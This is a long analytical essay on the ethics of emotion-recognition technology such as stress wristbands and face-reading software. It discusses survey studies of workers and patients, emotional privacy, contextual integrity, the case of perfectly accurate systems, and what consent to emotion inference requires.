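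Emotion-sensing systems can enforce this work. A customer service representative told Roemmich and colleagues that when the software rated her as not perky enough, she got "a whisper" through the system to smile more. She and the healthcare aide, both Black women, described having to stay cheerful with racist customers and patients while software assessed them. Software that scores only the worker's tone can't make allowances for such a call, as a supervisor who overheard it could.

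Performing an emotion also protects workers. A person who smiles through a bad day keeps her employer from knowing about it, and several workers valued that. The teacher in the study, whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons, lowered her tone so that the software wouldn't reveal her disagreement with a lesson plan. Roemmich and colleagues conclude that the software both requires workers to perform emotions and is used to detect the feelings they hide.

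Body sensors would probably make this worse. Surface acting, such as smiling, can be enough to get a good score from a camera, but a worker would have to actually be calm to get one from Ana's band. She could try to talk herself into calm all day, avoid the tasks that excite her, or take a drug that slows the heart. None of the workers described a wearable, so this is a prediction. But two who were monitored through video and sound said they felt unable even to have certain feelings at work. The teacher feared that her employer would investigate her if she got "a little heated".

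Workers put up with emotional labour partly because nobody is checking most of the time. Employers demanded cheerfulness, and managers listened in on calls, long before they had software to do it, so a defender could say that the technology only makes an old demand more consistent. But a system that checks every minute removes the breaks that help make the demand tolerable.

### What 395 people expected

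*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a larger group of 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample matched to the population by age, sex and race, and 106 from groups the researchers thought most at risk: people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. Most were current, former or future employees, though the study didn't require this. Each person rated 28 short scenarios in which an employer detected emotions from either speech and writing or facial expressions, but never from body sensors, for purposes such as spotting mental illness early. They then wrote freely about the benefits and risks to themselves.

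Thirty-two per cent saw no benefit to themselves, even though every scenario had suggested one. The benefits people mentioned included better awareness and support from employers (31 per cent), early detection of health problems (16 per cent) and safety (11 per cent). Fifty-one per cent raised concerns about privacy, 36 per cent feared wrong inferences that employers would take at face value, and 33 per cent feared unfair decisions about firing, pay or promotion. These figures count people who brought up a subject without being asked about it, so they are probably lower than the share who would have agreed if asked directly.

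Around 8 per cent said they would change their behaviour to suit the system. One disabled participant expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking" (acting as other people expect), even when alone in the office. Another would fake a smile to hide her mental state from her employer. Only 3.5 per cent mentioned refusing, for example by quitting, which many workers can't afford to do.

### Would accurate readings fix it?

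Corvite and colleagues argue that some of these harms would remain even if developers removed the errors and the bias. One way to test this is to suppose that Ana's employer has a band that is perfectly accurate for everyone, and go through the participants' fears again.

A perfect band would remove the fear of wrong inferences, which was the second most common worry, and the fear that the band will misread some groups more than others. It would reduce the fear of unfair decisions but not remove it. The band would never call Ana stressed when she was keen, but it would identify a colleague who really was depressed, and a manager could pass him over for promotion because of it. The pregnant healthcare worker's case shows how this might happen, since her employer acted on a feeling she really had.

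Workers would still have to manage their emotions in front of a sensor that couldn't be fooled. If their bonuses depended on cheerfulness, they would have to feel cheerful, because they could no longer fake it. Accurate readings also make the loss of privacy worse, because they reveal more than inaccurate ones.

The claim holds, but Corvite and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it than it supports. They suggest that the harms may be "inescapable" and ask whether employers can defensibly use the technology at all. Each harm that survives the test depends on someone other than Ana seeing the reading and having a reason to use it against her. Accuracy can't remove these harms, but the promotion problem and the performance would largely vanish if the same perfect band showed its readings only to Ana and not to the operator.

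The survey also can't establish the claim on its own. The researchers used the fears people expressed about systems in general to infer which harms a perfect system would still cause, and they didn't ask people to assume a perfect one. A few participants did consider that case, and one worried that an accurate system might draw her attention at an inconvenient time to feelings she hadn't noticed.

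Corvite and colleagues doubt that employers would use even accurate readings to help workers. They rely on the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama's view that technology amplifies people's existing intentions, and they think companies rarely intend to put workers' wellbeing ahead of profit. If they are right about an employer, a better sensor will make things worse. But the same theory implies that a sensor could do more good in the hands of someone who means well. One participant, who had been overworked, hoped that a system would alert his employer to his burnout without any penalty for him. An accurate record might even help a worker whose manager doesn't believe her. She could keep the readings herself and show them when she chose, without the risk of her employer seeing all of them.

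### Readings in healthcare

A clinic looks like a better place for other people to use these readings, because staff have a duty to the patient and usually keep what they learn confidential. Roemmich and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, analysed written answers from 395 US adults about using emotion AI in mental healthcare. People hoped it would improve diagnosis, help patients disclose things they found hard to say, and identify those at risk of harming themselves or others. They also feared biased or mistaken diagnoses, false identification of people as dangerous, and less say for patients in their own treatment. The hopes and fears concern almost the same functions, so which of them came true would depend largely on how well the system worked and how clinicians used it. The study covers only people's expectations, so it can't show what happens to patients.

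Clinicians also have powers that most managers lack. In Corvite's workplace survey, a participant with a mental health condition feared being "5150'd" because of a computer's assessment. The term comes from the section of California law that allows the authorities to hold someone for up to 72 hours. For a person who isn't in danger, three days of detention is a very serious harm, and an alert from one of today's systems could not justify it.

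Failing to detect distress can be even worse. Some people who die by suicide never told a clinician they were thinking of it, which is the main reason developers want to detect distress that patients hide. But a low distress reading from a wristband is poor evidence that a patient is safe. If a busy nurse takes "calm" as a reason not to ask about suicidal thoughts, the patient is worse off than without the device.

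Staff can avoid most of this if nurses treat a high reading as a reason to ask how a patient is, but never treat a low one as a reason not to ask. This is somewhat less efficient, which a hospital that bought the system to save staff time may not like.

### Seizures, distress and drowsy drivers

Acting on another person's sensor readings is easiest to defend when that person can't speak for themselves when they need to. Someone having a convulsive seizure can't call for help, and people with epilepsy sometimes die after seizures that nobody witnessed, often at night. Rosalind Picard, who coined the term "affective computing", later co-founded Empatica, whose wristband detects convulsive seizures from movement and skin conductance. US regulators cleared it in 2018.

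A seizure alarm can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. If only one in ten is real, responding is justified when B, the benefit of responding to a real seizure, is more than nine times C, the harm of responding to a false alarm. A false alarm makes a parent lose some sleep, but responding to a real seizure may save a life, so a detector with a worse record than Ana's band can still be justified. However, a family tired of false alarms may switch the device off and miss a real seizure.

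The seizure band uses some of the same signals as a stress band, but it signals a seizure rather than a feeling. Whoever responds can see at once whether the alarm was right, and doctors can test the device against brain recordings and video. The only way to check a stress reading is to ask the person.

People who can't speak are a harder case, because their carers often want to know what they are feeling. In 2019, Matthew Goodwin and colleagues fitted wristbands to 20 young people with autism in a psychiatric hospital, most of whom spoke little or not at all, and tried to predict a minute ahead when a patient would become aggressive towards others. Given one moment that came before an outburst and one that didn't, a general model picked the right one 71 per cent of the time, and models trained on each individual did so 84 per cent of the time.

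How useful that minute is depends on what staff do with it. If they turned down the noise, stopped making demands or offered a break, a false alarm would do the child no harm, but if they restrained the child in advance, it would lead them to assault someone who had done nothing and couldn't object. Carers also need some way to find out when a reading is wrong. If they suspect that noise is the cause, they can reduce it and see whether the child settles. Such checks matter more for someone who can't speak than for Ana, who can at least say that the band is mistaken.

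Drowsy drivers can speak for themselves, but they may judge their own state poorly, because people who are short of sleep often underestimate how impaired they are. A lorry driver who nods off can also kill others who never agreed to the risk. Tiredness is a bodily condition with visible signs, such as closing eyes, and cameras like those from Visage Technologies look for these signs in the driver's face. A production supervisor interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues accepted the case for detecting fatigue around dangerous machinery, even though she feared that software would misread her face, which people often take for stern or upset.

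When a camera in a truck detects that the driver is drowsy, an alarm in the cab provides most of the safety benefit, because the driver is the one who has to stop. If the camera also sends every alert to the company, the company can use them to fix schedules that leave drivers exhausted, or to discipline the drivers. Drivers who expect discipline will look for ways around the camera, and drivers paid by the mile may keep driving despite the alarm. A company serious about safety would therefore pay drivers for rest stops.

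These cases differ from the harmful ones mainly in whether the help requires someone else to know. Someone else has to hear a seizure alarm because the person having the seizure can't act on it. Ana can take a break or ask for a lighter workload without her manager seeing her stress score. Anyone who does need to know should be there to help, should get only the information the help requires, and shouldn't be able to use it for anything else. Ana's employer meets none of these conditions, although it might sincerely describe the band as a wellness benefit.

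Calling a system a safety measure doesn't by itself justify acting on its readings either. Some of Corvite's participants wanted employers to detect colleagues who might become violent. This differs from detecting drowsy drivers, because closing eyes lead quite directly to a crash, while almost everyone who gets angry at work harms nobody. The production supervisor said that she could be angry enough to want to shoot someone without ever doing it. Since workplace violence is rare, nearly all the alerts would be false, as they were for the imagined spies, and some groups would be wrongly flagged more often than others. Lauren Rhue's 2018 study of photographs of basketball players found that face-reading software judged Black players angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling. Employers would still feel pressure to act on nearly every alert, because they might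 worry about being sued if they ignored one and violence followed.

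## Why an accurate reading can still intrude

According to her colleague, the software correctly detected the pregnant healthcare worker's low mood, but she lost emotional privacy. Emotional privacy is a person's claim to decide who learns what they feel and how they learn it.

In her thesis, Prégent treats emotional privacy as an ability with two levels. Actual emotional privacy concerns a single occasion, such as whether Ana hides her irritation in one meeting, while standing emotional privacy concerns whether she still has the means to try. People lose actual emotional privacy whenever they blush or sigh, and usually nobody has wronged them. Prégent therefore says that a person's moral right to emotional privacy is violated only if something defeats the standing ability. A manager who secretly checks Ana's readings once has probably not defeated it, yet she has a fair complaint. But Prégent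 means the right to supplement older privacy rights, which already cover secret checks.

Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, define the term more broadly, to include freedom from emotional manipulation. Borrowing from the privacy scholar Alan Westin, they say it allows people to keep a feeling to themselves, share it only with those close to them, stay unidentified, or set limits that others should respect.

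### Raw data, minds and feelings

Emotional privacy is different from control over raw data, as one of Prégent's imagined cases shows. Alfred wears sensing glasses and a watch to manage his stress. At dinner with close friends, the system detects sexual desire while a friend's spouse is talking. His phone displays "arousal spike (87%)", and two guests see it. Although nobody has stolen or sold Alfred's heart-rate data and he chose the devices himself, he has lost the chance to deal privately with a feeling he had not acted on.

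Conversely, Ana might share plenty of biodata by posting her heart rate after every run without revealing how she feels. But she can't be sure her data will never reveal it. Davis and Ruotsalo (2024) point out in *Physiological Data* that heart-rate variability on its own reveals little beyond the state of someone's heart and circulation, but anyone who pairs it with a record of what the person was reading could estimate how they felt about each article. In their example, a news site offers to protect readers' wellbeing by recommending a healthier mix of stories. Readers agree to share their pulse without knowing that it will also reveal their private political opinions to the site.

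Mental privacy is the claim against having one's mind read. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed it as a human right in 2017, in response to advances in devices that record the brain. It overlaps with emotional privacy when such a device is used to detect feelings. In *Wired Emotions* (2019), Steinert and Friedrich discuss brain–computer interfaces that do this, and worry that these interfaces could detect states the wearer does not want to share.

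Mental privacy covers parts of the mind that have little to do with emotion. *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* (Uguz, 2025) reports that schools in China tested brain-scanning headbands on thousands of children to find those who weren't paying attention. Attention isn't a feeling, so a child could object on grounds of mental privacy even if the headband revealed nothing about mood. Emotional privacy also covers things outside the mind, such as a steady voice or a polite smile, and what other people may take them to mean. Prégent stresses this because she thinks earlier writers focused too much on emotion as an inner state.

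### The norms of a setting

It is fine for Ana's doctor to know that she is stressed, but not for her manager to know. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains the difference with contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. Five details describe any flow, and changing one can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

| Detail | Ana talks to her doctor | Ana's reading appears on a dashboard |
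|---|---|---|
| Type of information | How she feels | How the software says she feels |
| Whom it is about | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | Ana | The band and its software |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her manager |
| Terms | In confidence, when she chooses to speak | Automatic, and kept on file |

If the dashboard breaks the norms of the workplace, it does so whether or not the reading is right, because accuracy is not among the five details. A perfectly accurate band could therefore still wrong Ana.

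A new flow of information can break a norm and still be acceptable, since norms are sometimes bad. Nissenbaum's test therefore has another stage: judging whether the new flow serves the values and purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one. An alarm that wakes a parent when a child has a seizure breaks the norm that children's bodies go unmonitored at night, but it easily passes this stage.

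Prégent thinks the theory of contextual integrity gives too much weight to whatever has become normal. In another of her cases, a hospital uses emotion monitors to check whether surgeons are fit to operate. Marie, a senior surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, arrives at work glad to have something else to think about. A screen displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of colleagues who know her for her composure, and the system locks her out of signing orders. Because the hospital followed due process, the flow of information matches its official norms, and Prégent worries that it would count as acceptable under contextual integrity.

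A defender of the theory might reply that a rule an employer wrote for itself is poor evidence of medicine's norms. The later stage of Nissenbaum's theory also lets us ask whether the announcement helps patients. It might, if distressed surgeons make more mistakes, but a confidential word with Marie would protect patients just as well. Prégent recommends a private check of this kind unless the hospital can show that only an open one works.

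Davis and Ruotsalo argue that people can judge who should have some data only if they roughly understand what others could do with it, and nobody yet knows everything a heart trace might reveal when combined with other records. One answer is to treat each inference from the data as a new type of information. Ana's agreement that an app may store her pulse would then not cover her moods, and the company would have to justify storing those separately.

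### What a colleague notices

Ana's colleagues can already see her foot tapping and hear the edge in her voice. If noticing these signs doesn't wrong her, it is unclear why inferring her emotions from a wristband would.

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made this argument about street cameras in 2007, and later about devices that read the brain. Nobody thinks that a neighbour watching the street from her window violates anyone's privacy. If a camera does, Ryberg says, the difference "must lie inherently in the way each of the two operate", and he finds none. Annabelle Lever replied that the state has coercive power that a neighbour lacks, and Benjamin Goold replied that institutions can monitor people systematically and keep the data. Ryberg was not persuaded that either point concerns privacy. Prégent uses the same challenge to defend emotion-sensing systems. There are four likely places to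 look for the difference.

One reason an accurate reading can intrude is that people can't withhold what a sensor measures. Davis and Ruotsalo observe that someone who wants to hide an opinion online can refrain from liking or commenting, whereas a wearable keeps collecting signals even when its wearer does nothing. But Ana can't help blushing either, and a colleague who sees her blush has not wronged her. The larger difference is that the colleague can look away, and both can carry on as though nothing happened. As Prégent notes of Alfred's dinner, it is harder to pretend not to have seen a notification.

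Constant recording is a better candidate, because a file can be searched years after a glance would have been forgotten, for a purpose nobody had in mind at the time. The comparison with people works against Ryberg here. Suppose a colleague wrote down every sigh and frown of Ana's for a year. She would be right to feel watched, even though he used only his eyes and a notebook. Goold made a similar point about peeping Toms and stalkers. Ordinary noticing is harmless partly because people do so little of it, so it isn't acceptable in every amount just because humans do it.

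Scale also helps explain why an accurate reading can intrude. A manager with 400 staff can't study each person's moods, but software can, and it can rank them. Ana can then no longer count on going unnoticed among her colleagues. Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, since she would object to a band that monitored only her.

The remaining difference is that a dashboard is one-sided. When a colleague looks worried about her, Ana can see him looking and tell him that she is fine or that she slept badly. He may change his mind, and she learns something about him too. A manager can read the dashboard without being seen or answered. This one-sidedness explains much of what is wrong in Ana's office, but mutual monitoring can also take away privacy. If everyone at Alfred's table had worn the same glasses, they would all have lost some privacy.

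None of the four is enough alone, and none is unique to machines, as the example of the colleague who keeps a notebook shows. But people ordinarily have some influence over how others read them, and together the four can take it away. Prégent goes further and argues that a fully functional system differs in kind from human perception. She compares this to mobile phones, which improved in small steps until they had become general-purpose computers on which calls were a minor feature. But she admits that such a threshold is hard to locate, and she assumes, by definition, that fully functional systems have crossed it, which a critic like Ryberg could reject.

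Observing someone can be wrong even when it differs only in degree from harmless observation. For example, a neighbour who logs every time you leave the house for a year has done something wrong, although a neighbour who just sees you leave has not.

### Systems that work perfectly

Most criticism of emotion-sensing systems concerns their errors, so developers can reply that they will fix them. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, sets the errors aside and imagines a system that combines several kinds of signal, works in real time, adjusts to individuals and cultures, and is nearly always right about what people feel. She says this doesn't require emotions to have fixed bodily signatures, only enough regularity for a system to infer broad categories such as anger or sadness. That is still a large assumption, given how poorly the tested devices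 perform, but it lets her ask which objections would remain if the system were accurate.

Her argument depends on a distinction between spontaneous expressions, such as a wince, and intentional ones, such as the smile a mother gives a toddler who is learning to walk. Intentional expressions do things as well as reveal them:

1. People use intentional expressions to apologise, reassure, encourage, keep the peace and commit themselves to a course of action.
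2. These acts work partly because nobody can see straight through them. Others have to interpret the expression in its context, and remain open to correction.
3. A trusted and accurate reading replaces that interpretation with a diagnosis of the feeling underneath.
4. So the acts stop working, and people lose the goods that depend on them.
5. The loss comes from the accuracy, so greater accuracy can be a reason for restraint.

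Suppose Ben has talked over his colleague Ana in a meeting and later apologises to her. He is still irritated, but he softens his voice because he knows he was wrong and intends to do better. Ordinarily, Ana can accept the apology, and his irritation will probably pass. But if her glasses display "irritated" above his head, she may decide that he doesn't mean it. Prégent's other examples are a doctor who steadies her voice for a frightened patient and a teacher who hides his frustration from a struggling pupil. All three people hide what they feel, and we would normally call them considerate.

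Some of these expressions are what Prégent calls aspirational. A woman who tells her brother that she forgives him may still be angry, and may be saying it as a way of coming to forgive him. She has taken on an obligation that he can hold her to. A system that reported her anger at that moment would be correct, but it could make it harder for her to forgive him.

The first step has good support. The psychologist Gerben van Kleef has shown that people routinely infer others' goals and intentions from their expressions and adjust their behaviour in negotiations and groups accordingly. The fourth step is a prediction about machines that do not exist, so no experiment has tested it.

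### The case for transparency

Supporters of such machines, often the companies that make them, say they would bring more honesty. People can hide contempt behind politeness and use kindness to exploit others. A voter might like to know whether a minister is sorry, and an old man might like to know whether the charming stranger at his door wishes him well. Being able to hide feelings protects swindlers as well as considerate doctors.

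Prégent accepts that transparency could prevent some harm, but argues that deception and tact depend on the same conditions, so a society can't abolish deception without losing tact too. She opposes spreading closer scrutiny through ordinary life, though it may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings that have their own standards of evidence and accountability.

Prégent also disputes the view of sincerity behind the demand for transparency, on which an apology is sincere if the speaker feels guilty while making it. She says that we ordinarily judge an apology's sincerity by whether the speaker stands by it and shows this over time. In her third imagined case, an interior minister apologises on television after a teenager's murder while viewers' phones display "remorse (10%)". Commentators discuss the score and ignore the minister's reasons. The minister may have given twenty such addresses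 and, like a police officer who regularly brings families bad news, may have had to become detached to keep doing it. The minister's apology should be judged by what her government does next.

This seems to me the strongest part of the exchange, and it can be pushed further than Prégent takes it. Even a perfect emotion sensor would detect feelings, not intentions. A practised swindler may be cheerful and fond of his victims, and an honest salesman may be terrified. Polygraph tests have the same weakness. So the old man at his door would be less protected than the case for transparency implies.

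A harder objection is that people would adapt, as they have to other changes in what strangers can find out about them. Prégent answers that the new customs would not serve the same purpose as the old ones. If people judged forgiveness by detected feelings, nobody could take responsibility for a stance until their feelings matched it.

That answer would also rule out apologies between long-married couples, who often know that the other is still cross and accept the apology anyway. Some value it more because they can see the effort. Ana could learn to treat "irritated" in the same way, as a fact about Ben's mood for the next ten minutes. Apologies would still work if people stopped treating readings as verdicts on character. Prégent calls the danger affective determinism, meaning that people take a detected feeling as proof of whether someone is sincere, trustworthy or good. This habit does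 more to destroy apologies than being able to read someone's feelings does.

Reassurance is less likely to survive the display of emotions. A child whose father says that everything will be fine, while a screen shows that he is afraid, can't use a subtler understanding of emotion to feel safe. Politeness between people who dislike each other would suffer too. The habit of treating readings as conclusive would be hardest to break among people who judge others for a living, such as managers and immigration officers.

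Prégent's argument therefore gives a reason for restraint, which is strongest where people use expressions to comfort others or keep the peace, and where whoever reads the emotions has power over the person sensed. It gives little reason to stop a man from privately monitoring his own pulse. In *Stellingen*, a list of propositions that accompanies the thesis, Prégent says that the ethical risks come mainly from future accuracy rather than present errors. But present errors matter more for a call-centre worker whose hoarse voice lowers her empathy score.

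### What moved 685 people's judgments

Roemmich and Andalibi collected some evidence on Prégent's and Nissenbaum's claims about what people care about. Between October 2021 and February 2022 they surveyed 300 US adults chosen to match the population by age, sex and race, and 385 more who were people of colour, trans or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness. The written answers that Corvite and colleagues analysed came from the same project.

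Each participant rated their comfort with Corvite's 28 workplace scenarios and 28 matching ones about healthcare providers, from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). Each set combined two kinds of input (the person's speech and writing, or images of their face) with fourteen purposes. Guided by contextual integrity, the researchers held the other conditions fixed by telling participants to assume that they had consented, that the recipient would keep the information indefinitely, and that the recipient would not share it unless the scenario said so.

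People's comfort depended much more on the setting than on the type of data analyzed. Average comfort was about 33 at work and 50 in healthcare, in both groups. People were 3 to 5 points more comfortable with the analysis of speech and text than of faces.

To measure the effect of purpose, the researchers compared each one with a vague baseline, "data-driven insights" into wellbeing. These are some of the changes in comfort among the 300 people matched to the population:

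| Purpose | At work | In healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Infer who might harm others | +6.4 | No clear change |
| Share with academic researchers | +4.2 | −2.6 |
| Infer who might harm themselves | +3.2 | No clear change |
| Infer mental health for a group only | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Diagnose neurological disorders early | No clear change | +2.2 |
| Infer each individual's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Develop a therapy chatbot | No clear change | −7.9 |

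Early diagnosis of disorders such as dementia was the only purpose that raised patients' comfort above the baseline. At work, people preferred group results to individual ones, as a privacy theorist would expect. Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that Nissenbaum's list needs purpose as a sixth detail. The data show that purpose matters when the other details stay the same, but her theory may already cover it in the step of judging whether a flow of information serves the ends of its setting.

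Personal trust mattered more than any purpose. Two people 50 points apart on a 100-point scale of trust in an employer's handling of sensitive information would differ in comfort by about 27 points, several times the gap between the best and worst purposes. People who considered emotional information especially sensitive were less comfortable, particularly at work. General worry about privacy made no clear difference, which supports Nissenbaum's view that privacy judgments depend on the setting.

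Roemmich and Andalibi say that participants from the minority groups consistently had greater privacy concerns. But the averages for the two samples were almost identical, and a single figure for all minority participants would hide differences between the groups. In the second sample, trans and non-binary people were about 15 points less comfortable than men with emotion inference in healthcare, while Black participants were about 7 points more comfortable than white ones.

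Comfort is also an imperfect guide to right and wrong. Workers were most comfortable with software that looked for dangerous colleagues, though almost all of its alerts would be false. Most of the purposes sounded helpful, which may have raised the ratings. The results may not carry over to wristbands, since none of the scenarios involved body sensors. Roemmich and Andalibi cite earlier research in which people considered sensor data fairly harmless because they could not see how anyone could infer their emotions from it. Those people might have been comfortable with Ana's band for the same reason.

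### Can a false reading violate privacy?

*When machines misread our feelings* (2025), from IFOW, a British institute that studies work, describes misreading as a threat to "emotion privacy", and many people would agree. But if violating privacy means finding out something private, it is hard to see how Ana's manager violates hers when he sees "Stressed, 82", because he learns nothing true about how she feels.

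Measuring someone's body to find out what she feels is an intrusion, and misrepresenting her feelings is a separate wrong. Suppose the company's software, without a sensor, picks a random word and number to describe each employee's feelings, and the manager believes it. Ana has a serious complaint because she has been misrepresented, but nobody has looked into her life. If the company instead measures her body all day through a wristband to find out what she feels, it intrudes even if it learns nothing, just as someone who steals a diary and can't decipher the handwriting has still violated the owner's privacy.

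A false reading can also reduce someone's privacy indirectly. Suppose a colleague of Ana's takes medicine that speeds up his heart, and the band shows him as stressed every afternoon. To correct the mistake, he has to tell his manager about his illness, which he could have kept private if the reading had been accurate.

A false inference is not in itself a breach of privacy, although the monitoring behind it usually is, and correcting it may cause another breach. The misrepresentation and the monitoring therefore need separate remedies. If the company corrects Ana's record, the monitoring is still in place, and if it only deletes her pulse data, her file still describes her as "stressed".

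Prégent rejects the view that privacy is lost only when someone actually gains access to information. At Marie's hospital, she says, the colleagues who saw the screen had no access to what Marie really felt, and it still overrode her composure. On that reasoning, the random software could violate emotional privacy too, as long as people believed it. Prégent developed the idea for accurate systems and doesn't say whether it extends this far. It would be odd to say that a machine has invaded Ana's privacy without receiving any information about her, but if her office trusted the software, she would be as unable to manage how others saw her as if it trusted a perfect band.

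### Better accuracy, deeper intrusion

When developers respond to criticism by reducing their systems' errors, the systems tend to expose more of what people really feel. Katirai describes this as a dilemma between misjudging people and exposing them.

A band that could distinguish keenness from dread would have to draw on other records about Ana, such as her calendar and messages. Davis and Ruotsalo see the greatest risk of abuse in companies combining body signals with other records. Ana would be exposed even before the band became accurate, because the company would already have her data, and it would still have it if the project failed.

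Making errors fairer also requires some intrusion, because a company can't find out whether a band misreads people with dark skin, heart disease or depression without knowing which wearers have them. It could recruit paid volunteers, as medical researchers do, which is much less intrusive than collecting the information from every employee who wears the device.

A system can both misread people and intrude on their privacy. Davis and Ruotsalo point out that a model that can confidently classify only a small fraction of signals may still reveal something a person wanted to hide. Ana's band could be wrong about most of her meetings but right about the one where she was frightened of her manager, and he would not know which readings were correct.

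Some improvements avoid the dilemma. A band that gives no reading when the evidence is weak makes fewer mistakes without collecting anything new. A band that calculates its readings on Ana's wrist and shows them only to her can become more accurate without telling her manager more. Neither gives her employer what it wanted from the product, a way to know how Ana feels without relying on her to say.

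## What consent to emotion inference requires

Ana's employer might hope that asking permission will settle her objections. Suppose before she put on the wristband, she signed a form that read "I agree to the collection of heart-rate and activity data to support my wellbeing." When she complains that her manager can see "Stressed, 82", he shows her the form.

Ana did agree to something. But a sensor that feeds a dashboard involves four different things, and she could accept some and refuse others.

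| What the person agrees to | What happens | Who might agree to it |
|---|---|---|
| Being measured | A sensor records biodata | A runner who wants only her heart rate |
| Having a feeling inferred | Software turns the biodata into a reading | A research volunteer who would rather not see the results |
| Being shown the inference | The person sees the reading | A man who wants warning of panic attacks but tells nobody about them |
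| Having it shared | Someone else sees the reading | A patient who lets her therapist see it, but not her employer |

Some researchers already make similar distinctions. In *Returning Individual Research Results from Digital Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, Shen, Baum and colleagues (2023) discuss studies that track people's mental health through their phones and wearables. They separate raw data from processed data, such as hours slept per night, and from interpreted data, such as a comparison of this week's sleep with the person's usual pattern. They count only interpreted data as a "result". Ana's form mentions raw data, but the 82 is a result by that definition. MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments* also lets each participant choose separately whether to be alerted to what an experiment may reveal about them.

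The argument that Ana's signature doesn't cover the dashboard is short:

1. Consent to an act permits that act and its necessary parts, and nothing else.
2. An operator can measure someone's body without inferring a feeling, showing a reading or sharing one.
3. So consent to measurement does not by itself permit inference, display or sharing.

Consent to an operation covers the surgeon's first cut, because nobody can operate without it, but it doesn't cover removing a mole that the surgeon happens to notice. Similarly, consent to measuring a person's pulse doesn't cover inferring emotions from it, because the measurement can be made without the inference, as athletes' chest straps have done for years. But if Ana agrees to let software infer stress from her pulse, she has also agreed to let it measure her pulse, because the inference depends on the measurement.

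Expecting an inference is different from permitting it, just as someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked may expect a thief to take it without permitting the theft. Her manager might argue that she must have expected the inference because everyone knows a pulse rises under stress, but that would not show that she consented to it.

Ana also doesn't consent to stress inference merely by clicking "agree" under a clause about using data "to provide insights", though the company may reply that its terms of service cover everything. Broad consent can be valid, as when people who give blood samples to medical research sometimes agree to future studies that nobody has designed yet. But those donors know that they are agreeing to unknown uses, an ethics committee normally reviews each new study, and their employers don't receive the results. Ana has none of these protections, and the company that wrote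 the clause also decides what counts as an insight. If the clause covered stress, it would also cover guesses about whether she is pregnant or attracted to a colleague, and hardly anyone thinks that clicking "agree" permits those.

### Where each condition fails

Consent is usually valid only if the person understands what they are agreeing to, agrees voluntarily, agrees to something specific, and can withdraw. *Ethical Considerations and Checklist for Affective Research With Wearables* (Behnke, Saganowski and colleagues, 2024) provides an ethics checklist for researchers who study emotion with wearables. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (2026) found that the researchers behind 3 of 14 datasets did not report approval from an ethics board.

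That review says people should learn what data researchers collect, how they process it, who can see it, how long they keep it and whether they may reuse it, including for commercial purposes. Ana could know all of this and still think "Stressed, 82" means the band has detected stress. To understand the inference, she would also need to know that the band can't distinguish eagerness from dread and that most of its alerts may be wrong.

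One way to check understanding is to test people before they sign. *A multimodal dataset of harmful simulated behaviours in high-risk clinical settings* (2026), which recorded heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, required a short conversation and a written comprehension checklist before participants signed. An employer could ask Ana whether someone who feels excited might get a high score. If she answers no, she isn't ready to consent. But the employer may not know the answer either, because makers such as Garmin don't publish how their scores work.

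Consent is most obviously involuntary when someone threatens a worker's job, but it can be involuntary without any threat, because refusing can itself reveal something about the worker. Suppose 20 of 100 employees are struggling. Sixteen of them refuse the band, and so do eight others who simply dislike surveillance. Two-thirds of the 24 refusals then come from people who are struggling, compared with a fifth of the whole staff, so a list of refusals is better evidence than an alert that is right 39 per cent of the time. The eight others now have a reason to sign up, to avoid suspicion, and once they do, every remaining refusal comes from someone who is struggling. Employees then can't refuse safely, even though nobody has forced them to join. The employer can prevent this only by making sure that managers never find out who refused.

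Consent is hard to make specific because companies can develop new inferences after they have collected the data. Suppose that in two years the wellness company buys a model that estimates depression from heart data and runs it on Ana's old recordings. She can't have agreed to that, because the model didn't exist when she consented. Davis and Ruotsalo compare body data with digital marketing, whose effects on society have become clearer each year, long after people began handing over their data.

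If an update lets the model make a new kind of statement about Ana, the company should ask for her consent again or not run the updated model on her recordings. It need not ask about updates that only improve an inference she has already accepted, because if it asked after every update, she might soon click "yes" to everything without reading it.

Withdrawal works well for measurement, since Ana can take the band off. MIT Media Lab also lets participants have their data deleted at any time. But after the data is deleted, a manager will still remember that Ana was "stressed" throughout March, and she won't get back a presentation that he reassigned. Taking off the band can also reveal something about how she feels, especially in the week after a bad performance review. Because sharing is the hardest of the four to undo, it needs the clearest agreement beforehand.

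### Reynolds and Picard's ethical contracts

Designers could replace vague consent terms with clear ones. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, Reynolds and Picard (2004) started from the idea that designers build moral decisions into a device, including which emotions it recognises, who sees the results and what they may do with them. Users normally have to discover these decisions by using the device. Reynolds and Picard wanted designers to write them down in an "ethical contract" that users could accept or reject.

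They based this on contractualism, a family of moral theories that ground right and wrong in agreement. The version they cite, which descends from Kant, holds that respecting people means acting on principles that we could justify to each of them. A signature is only weak evidence that a practice meets this standard. Ana might sign unfair terms because she needs the job, while a seizure alarm might be easy to justify to someone who is unconscious and can't sign.

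To test the idea, they ran a web questionnaire and randomly assigned people to see contracts or not. Each person read four imagined scenarios in which a program recommended music or news after detecting joy, anger, sadness or excitement. The sensors were a camera that read facial expressions and a mouse that detected muscle tension, so the evidence applies to wristbands only by analogy. The contract group also read who could see the emotion data, how the system assessed emotions, and that the website would use the data only to recommend content. This group was promised anonymity and asked to imagine having used the system for a month, during which it had kept to the contract.

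Of 125 responses, 64 were complete (33 without a contract and 31 with one). On a scale from 1 ("completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), people rated the effect on their privacy at an average of 2.6 without a contract and 3.4 with one. The contract group was slightly more comfortable, though this could be due to chance, and was no more willing to use the system.

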